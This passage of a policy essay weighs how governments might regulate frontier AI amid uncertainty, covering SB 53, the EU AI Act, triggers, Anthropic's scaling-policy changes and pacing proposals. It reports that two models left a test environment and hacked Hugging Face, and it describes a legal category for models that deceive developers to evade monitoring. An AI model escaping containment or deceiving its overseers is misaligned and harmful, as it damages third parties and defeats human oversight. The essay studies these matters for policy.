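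Fast growth creates another gap, because the threshold applies to revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that earns $400 million in 2026 and grows tenfold, as Anthropic has done, earns $4 billion in 2027 but does not become a "large" developer until January 2028. The California Legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this may require further legislation.

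### Use and harm

Some laws regulate AI systems according to how they are used, so regulators don't need to know the most a model can do. The EU's AI Act lists "high-risk" uses, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and a regulator can check whether a bank uses a system to assess loans. These rules suit harms from a known use, such as unfair treatment of job applicants by a hiring system.

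Rules based on how a system is used suit general-purpose models less well, because the same model can mark essays and search for software flaws. A simple tool that ranks job applications can face strict duties, while a model that could help plan a cyberattack is not covered because its customers use it for purposes the law doesn't list. Such rules also come too late for dangers that arise at the developer before release.

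These rules have also been the slowest to take effect. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the first major amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. Negotiators wanted the technical standards that explain the rules to be ready first.

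Other rules apply only after something has gone wrong. An incident is better evidence of danger than a test score, but a rule triggered by an incident can't prevent the first disaster. Lawmakers also have to define what counts as an incident, so they still face the problem of choosing a threshold.

Under SB 53, a critical safety incident generally requires a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, that could be the best available warning of something worse. But if the hack injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, the developer would have to report it only if the exception applied.

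### What regulators can find out

A similar event happened in July 2026. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post.

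Officials depend on developers for almost all the information they need to apply these laws, including compute totals, test results and how staff use unreleased models. Uuk describes an open letter that points out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

The least burdensome remedy is to require companies to report to regulators. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, a company must notify the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, within two weeks of a model meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will. In California, large developers must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally to the state, normally every three months. They must also publish a risk summary for each new model, but they can wait until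 the day of release, so officials may not see it before the public does.

Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment. SB 53 requires them to explain the redactions as far as they safely can and to keep the unredacted version for five years. It also protects employees working on safety risks who report a serious danger to the authorities, which gives the state a source of information the company does not control.

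Independent audits would let outsiders check the companies' reports. While narrowing SB 53, legislators dropped a requirement for such audits starting in 2030. The House draft would require them under federal law, twice a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times. Those companies have some of the strongest models now, but a list drawn up around them could miss a newcomer that builds a strong model, as DeepSeek did.

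The EU has gone furthest in giving officials direct access. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their sale. The fines are also large enough to matter. For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, a fine of 3% of revenue is almost $2 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

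The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model breached containment, including whether the breach affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that independent experts the Commission appointed in June contributed some of the questions.

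Regulators need enough staff to make use of their legal access. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people working for 11 weeks. At that rate, 36 people could complete around 60 assessments a year if they did nothing else. Assessing 30 models for four kinds of risk would require 120 assessments, and each could take more work than METR's, which examined only one question at one company that had agreed to cooperate.

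### Who can move the line

The AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so, but the text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged a change and that the Commission had not committed to one.

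California gave its officials less power. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. In the final version, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance if the law applies and whether outsiders can check this. These are good tests, but rules based on compute or revenue pass them more easily than rules based on capability, which is harder to verify.

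New York's amended law gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so the law could adapt faster. That flexibility leaves companies less certain, since they may start training a model under one rule and release it under another.

### The case against early rules

The EU's experience supports several objections to acting early. Its compute threshold was already outdated when enforcement began. Companies that prepared for the high-risk rules on time may have spent money more than a year too soon, while those that waited lost nothing. Companies also learn not to take deadlines seriously when a government often moves them.

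American officials have raised similar concerns. When Hochul signed the first RAISE Act, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter predecessor of SB 53, partly because a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous. That is a sound criticism of compute thresholds. Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold, but it mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, so a badly placed threshold does less harm.

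The Trump administration objects that 50 different state laws would burden developers. So far the two main state laws have converged because New York adopted California's definitions, and a company that complies with one has done much of the work of complying with the other. The objection would become stronger if more states chose their own thresholds. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the administration also opposes international regulation because it expects such regulation to hold back innovation. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, replies that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs. Neither side has much evidence yet, because the strongest enforcement powers are only a few months old.

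Doubt about AI's future can also help those who want no rules at all. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that technology leaders and investors make promises about AGI that nobody can check, and use them to present regulation as obsolete. The paper analyzes public statements, so it cannot show how far these promises have influenced lawmakers. It also treats AGI as a distant fiction, a view that is harder to defend after the advances of 2026. But it is a useful warning that companies benefit when officials conclude that a technology is too uncertain to regulate.

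The case against early rules is strongest when a law sets technical details that may soon be wrong. It is weaker against reporting duties, which are a small burden for a large developer and produce evidence that later rules will need. However, reporting does not necessarily prevent a dangerous release. A developer that accurately reported a dangerous model, followed its own framework and released the model anyway would not have violated SB 53.

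## Choosing policy without knowing how capable AI will become

Lawmakers who doubt that they can write good rules today can still prepare to write them later. They can hire people who know how to test models, require companies to report what they find, draft rules in advance, and set triggers. A trigger is an observable event, such as a model passing a certain test, that starts a review or a planned response. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends this approach, in which governments avoid overregulating now and build up their ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

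An invented example shows when that would be the best choice. Suppose "soon" means AGI exists by the end of 2035, and "late" means it comes later or never. The table gives society's loss under each option, including both harm from AI and the cost of the policy, in arbitrary units.

| Option | Loss if AGI comes soon | Loss if AGI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 20 | 30 | 30 |
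| Waiting | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Building capacity, with triggers | 35 | 8 | 15 |

### Expected loss, regret and the value of information

If *p* is the chance that AGI comes soon, the expected losses are:

- strict rules now: 20*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 10*p*
- waiting: 100*p*
- building capacity: 35*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 27*p*

Building capacity does better than waiting if *p* is above 8/73, or about 11%, and better than strict rules if *p* is below 22/37, or about 59%. Officials can therefore agree to build capacity without agreeing on a probability. Forecasts of 5% and 50% combine to 27.5% or 19%, depending on the pooling rule, and building capacity is the best option at either combined figure. Someone who firmly believes the 5% forecast should still prefer to wait.

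An official who refuses to name any probability can instead use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for what actually happened. If AGI comes soon, strict rules are best, so building capacity has a regret of 35 − 20 = 15. If AGI comes late, waiting is best, and building capacity has a regret of 8. Its largest regret is therefore 15, compared with 30 for strict rules and 80 for waiting, so the official would choose building capacity.

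Minimax regret selects the same policy whether the chance of AGI by 2035 is 1% or 99%, which is hard to defend if officials know anything about that chance. The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose an adviser adds a total ban on advanced AI, with a loss of 0 if AGI comes soon and 90 if it comes late. The ban's largest regret is 90, so minimax regret rules it out. But if AGI comes soon, the regret of every other option is now measured against the ban's loss of 0, which raises the largest regret of building capacity to 35. The largest regret of strict rules stays at 30, so minimax regret now selects them.

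The same table can be used to calculate the value of learning more. If the chance of AGI soon is 30%, building capacity has an expected loss of 16.1. An official who knew whether AGI was coming soon would choose strict rules if it was and wait if it was not, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6. Perfect information is therefore worth about 10 units.

Realistic studies are worth much less. If a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, a finding of "soon" raises the probability to 63% and a finding of "late" lowers it to 10%. Either finding changes the decision, but the expected loss falls only to 15, so the study is worth about one unit. A study that is right 70% of the time moves the probability to 50% or 16%. Building capacity is the best option in both cases, so the study is worth nothing for this decision. It could still help officials carry out the plan. Sarma and colleagues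 argue that better forecasting is mainly useful for showing what to watch and when to reconsider.

These results depend on the triggers working. If they fire late, building capacity might lose 70 instead of 35 when AGI comes soon. Its largest regret is then 50, and strict rules have the smallest maximum regret, at 30. In that case, building capacity has the lowest expected loss only if the chance of AGI soon is between 21% and 31%. Forecasts also become more valuable. At a 30% chance, the study that is right 70% of the time is worth about seven units instead of nothing.

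If officials can estimate *q*, the chance that the triggers fire in time, they can calculate the average loss when AGI comes soon as 70 − 35*q*. The largest regret is then 50 − 35*q*, which is below 30 only if *q* is above 57%.

### Scenario planning

In scenario planning, policymakers examine how each policy would fare in several detailed futures, without first deciding which is most likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, but it describes four paths to 2030 that governments can plan against, ranging from a stall in AI progress to an acceleration. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* developed these paths from expert advice and a trial version of the OECD's scale of AI capabilities.

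Britain has a separate set of five scenarios, which range from slower progress with less disruption than expected to a take-off in AI progress, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the Government Office for Science, describes them as tools for testing policy, not predictions. The office wants all departments to use them as a shared baseline, which would stop one ministry from planning for a plateau while another plans for mass unemployment.

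The value of a retraining scheme for office workers that opens in 2029 depends on how fast AI improves. If progress stalls, few people will need the scheme. If progress continues at its recent pace, it may open at about the right time. If progress accelerates, many workers will lose their jobs before it opens, and AI may already do the jobs it trains them for. To do tolerably well in all three cases, a government might set up the administration now, decide on the scheme's size later, and pay people directly if retraining stops working.

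Scenarios do not determine how much to spend on preparing for each future, and planners may come to favour the one that looks most comfortable. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning as defence ministries do. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability, and plans for harder cases often work well in easier ones. A small set of scenarios can also leave out what matters most. The OECD's scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, but a policy could fail at any speed because safeguards do not work or another government refuses to cooperate.

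### Robust decision making

Robust decision making extends scenario planning from a handful of futures to thousands. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out the approach at RAND in 2003 for long-term problems such as climate change, and water agencies in the American West have since used it to plan for drought. It works roughly as follows:

1. Officials and analysts agree on the goals, the options, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them.
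2. A computer runs each option through many combinations of the uncertain factors, without assigning probabilities to them.
3. Analysts take a promising option and search the results for the conditions in which it does badly.
4. They change the option to reduce that weakness and run the model again.
5. Officials compare the remaining options, and ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be to change their choice.

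In the invented example, the uncertain factors are when AGI comes and whether the triggers fire in time. The search would show that building capacity does badly when AGI comes soon and the triggers are late. Analysts might then add defences that need no trigger, such as more secure computer networks and better detection of new diseases.

| Option | AGI soon, triggers on time | AGI soon, triggers late | AGI late | Largest regret |
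|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Waiting | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Building capacity | 35 | 70 | 8 | 50 |
| Building capacity, with extra defences | 32 | 45 | 12 | 25 |

The new option has the smallest maximum regret, although it is not the best in any of the three futures. At a 30% chance of AGI soon, the extra defences add about two units to the expected loss if the triggers are certain to work. They are worth having if there is more than about a 29% chance that the triggers come late. Officials may find this chance easier to judge than the date of AGI, because it depends partly on how fast their own government can act.

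The quality of the results depends on the model and the range of futures analysts put into it. Water planners have decades of rainfall records and well-tested models of rivers. Nobody has a comparable model of how advanced AI would affect a country, so simulating thousands of futures could make the analysis look more thorough than it is.

### Matching triggers to policies

Sarma and colleagues propose basing different policies on different signals. Security policy should respond to demonstrated capabilities, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Officials therefore need access to models before release and should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines. They also have to consider whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders in practice.

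Governments should keep supporting research, computing infrastructure and training whatever the forecasts, because these programmes take years to mature and are expensive to stop and restart. Labour policy can wait for visible changes in jobs, wages or productivity, but governments have to prepare before then, because it takes years to legislate for better unemployment insurance, retraining and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, comparable new jobs might not appear in time for retraining to help.

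A security trigger has to fire early enough for the response to be ready before the danger arrives. Suppose a government wants a rule in force by the time models reach a 50% time horizon of one work month, or 167 hours, and needs a year to pass it. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow eightfold in that year, so the trigger has to be set at about 21 hours. The best models had already passed that level by November 2026. If the government drafts the rule beforehand and needs only two months to bring it into force, the trigger can be set at about 118 hours.

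Measurement error makes this harder. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody could be sure whether the model had passed a 21-hour trigger. A government that waits for certainty effectively sets its trigger higher than the law states.

Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic trip wires, partly for this reason. They argue that officials can't easily specify the right threshold in advance, that experts will dispute what it means when a model reaches it, and that the right response will depend on circumstances nobody foresaw. They also note that policy didn't change dramatically when AI passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks meant to last for years. They would instead use indicators to structure regular assessments, held more than once a year in case progress is fast.

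The history of ignored milestones could equally support automatic responses, since officials had not committed to acting when AI passed those milestones. As a compromise, a trigger could bring a limited, temporary measure into force unless a named official publicly decides against it. The official could still use judgement, but would have to defend a decision not to act. This approach suits cheap and reversible measures, such as more frequent reporting, better than a halt to training.

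Officials may soon have to respond to one of the triggers that Sarma and colleagues suggest, AI that can complete multi-week software projects on its own. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, twice the roughly 40 hours that the best models had reached in November. At the recent pace of doubling, a model could complete two-week projects half the time by about March 2027.

### Whether promised responses hold

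A trigger also fails if nobody carries out the response. Anthropic's safety policy is the best-documented case. The first version, published in September 2023, relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a specified level of capability, Anthropic would introduce specified safeguards, and if these were not ready in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause on 24 February 2026.

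Anthropic's promise had always been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, point to an escape clause in a footnote. In the 2023 version, the clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version also allowed this if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

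Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise before it had been tested.

According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly measures or even a pause. Any threshold has this weakness if the organisation that has to respond also judges whether it has been reached. The new version also dropped the lower of two thresholds for automated research, at which Anthropic had promised to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

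Some of the commitments held. Anthropic introduced its safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 and has kept them. It could do that alone and at reasonable cost, whereas a long pause could have made it lose its position in the industry. This is only one company's record, but it suggests promised responses are more likely to last when they are affordable and don't give competitors an advantage.

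Outsiders disagreed about how serious the withdrawal was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund reacted badly at first but became more positive, because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that a company won't keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that other companies, 11 of which had adopted similar policies, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

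Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused training in July, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

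These cases show that leading companies can stop for a while, and Anthropic's share price rose by about 7% after its announcement. But OpenAI was reacting to an incident, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented his company's delay as voluntary. Neither company was keeping a promise to pause at a particular threshold. Anthropic's delay is also only six weeks, in which time horizons would grow by about 27% if they double every four months. A company that accepts a delay this short might still refuse one long enough for competitors to overtake it.

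The main reason Anthropic gave for withdrawing its promise would not apply to one that also bound its competitors. In June the company argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," it said in a statement quoted by Quartz (2026). A national law would solve part of this problem, but governments can also change their minds, as the EU did when it postponed many of its duties for high-risk AI systems.

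### Precaution

A precautionary policy restricts a technology until its developers can show that it is safe. Its strictest form selects the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In the first table, that option is strict rules, which lose at most 30 units, while building capacity can lose 35. The policy selects strict rules even though building capacity does 22 units better if AGI comes late.

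*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies precaution globally. Under its draft treaty, governments would prevent the development of superintelligence until someone can develop it safely. The proposal acknowledges that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets and that inspections could leak sensitive information, but argues that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

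The most serious objection to a long halt is that it could make the eventual danger worse. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that computing power would pile up while governments restrict its use for AI research, so progress could be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that a halt is infeasible and would deprive people of great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

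Supporters of a halt can reply that a delay, unlike a catastrophe, is reversible, and that a treaty could limit the supply of chips as well as their use. These are good arguments for a halt that all the major powers can verify. They are much weaker if a large country could secretly break the halt, because that country might then develop superintelligence with less scrutiny than today's companies face.

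### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy proposal is resilience, which fits their view that AI will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. People who expect faster change also recommend it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes resilience a core part of a competitive national strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep its long-term options open, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

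The great advantage of building resilience is that it doesn't require knowing what a model can do. Secure networks help against human hackers, and disease surveillance helps against natural epidemics, so much of the spending is useful even if AI progress stalls. Resilience also doesn't depend on AI companies keeping their promises.

But some shocks may be too fast or too large to absorb. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, warns that in some fields defenders may be unable to develop countermeasures in time. It considers a future in which jumps in ability like the one with Claude Mythos arrive every week or even every day. Resilience also offers little protection if people permanently lose control of an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that attempts to control the technology can fail too, and that a society is worse off if it has no other defences when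 they do. That is a strong reason to invest in resilience, but it does not show that resilience is enough.

### Pacing development

Pacing slows AI development at its most dangerous stage without stopping it permanently. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to do this. About a week later the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the United States to start at home:

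- **A temporary pause.** Companies would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- **Shares of computing power.** At least 70% would go to outside customers and 25% to safety research whose results the companies publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could use AI to help develop new models only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
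- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum.

Limiting the computing power used for AI R&D slows progress less than proportionally. Suppose a company now uses 60% of its computing power to develop models and has to cut that to 5%, a twelvefold reduction. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress scales with R&D compute to the power of 0.45, so it would fall only to about a third of its old rate. The actual slowdown would be greater, because AI agents that do research need computing power too.

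The rule about older models suits uncertainty about capabilities because it has little effect if AI improves slowly. If time horizons double once a year, the newest model's horizon is 1.7 times as long as that of a model nine months older. If they double every four months, it is nearly five times as long, and if they double every two months, about 23 times. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development can therefore accept the rule without giving up much. The auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this.

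Amodei has proposed a shorter delay, in which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The trial may show whether the rule is workable, but it will hardly slow progress, since time horizons grow by about 8% in 14 days at the current pace.

The AI Futures Project considers the limit on risk the best system in principle, because it rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. But its illustrative limit of 1% a month is very high. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%. The risk estimates would also depend on judgement, so companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

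IFP would begin pacing only if AI reached the capability that people disagree about. Experts would first set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated research pose severe risks. If companies crossed those thresholds, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power to safety research or to putting existing AI to use. People who doubt that the thresholds will be reached could agree to this. But they would have to settle on the thresholds in advance, and Anthropic found its own thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected.

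The main objection to pacing in one country is that China would take the lead. The AI Futures Project replies that although American models are only about four to eight months ahead, China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it relies partly on learning from their models and methods. The United States could speed up again if China came close. Faster American progress also may not preserve the lead, since China could steal the models while security remains weak.

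This reply supports a short slowdown that companies use to improve security, but it depends on an uncertain estimate of China's independence. It also assumes that officials would notice China catching up in time to respond, which is another trigger that might come too late. For longer delays, the AI Futures Project would rely on an agreement with China. In *AI 2040*, its scenario of what it thinks should happen, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

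Its members agree that aggressive pacing should begin at roughly the point where AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts at the time put between 2027 and 2030. Some think beginning now would clearly be good, while others see little or no benefit. All favour starting with a moderate trial, so that companies and officials learn how to do it.

### Does preparing too early cost less than preparing too late?

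People who want governments to act now often argue that preparing too early is a smaller mistake than preparing too late. Sarma and colleagues reason that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are not ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it does not arrive until 2050, they argue, governments will have paid early for testing laboratories and trained experts that are useful anyway.

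The argument leaves out how likely each mistake is. When there are only two options, the chance of AGI soon at which they are equally good is:

break-even chance = cost of preparing too early ÷ (cost of preparing too early + cost of preparing too late)

In the first table, strict rules cost 30 more than waiting if AGI comes late and save 80 if it comes soon, so they are better than waiting only if the chance of AGI soon is above 30 / 110, or about 27%. At a 20% chance, waiting is still better, even though preparing too late costs almost three times as much as preparing too early. Building capacity, such as testing laboratories, costs 8 if it proves unnecessary and saves 65 if AGI comes soon, so it is better than waiting at any chance above about 11%. The argument that preparing too late costs more than preparing too early is therefore much stronger for building capacity than for strict rules,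 though people often use it for both.

The argument can also understate the harm of acting early. Sarma and colleagues point out that compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, that limits on open models can concentrate power in a few firms, and that restrictions may block defensive uses of AI. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. If such hidden harms doubled the loss from strict rules when AGI comes late, from 30 to 60, the break-even chance would rise to 43%. Without some estimate of these harms, the argument can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

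This argument is most convincing for cheap measures with other uses. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models. That is about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in September 2026. Even a modest chance of AGI by 2035 would justify spending that much on people who can tell the government what the models can do.

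However, it may already be late to start some preparations that seem premature. If AI can fully automate coding in 2027, the earliest of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts, a testing body that takes two years to staff will not be ready by then. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their proposals might not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right, and recommend that governments start with whatever they can do quickly.
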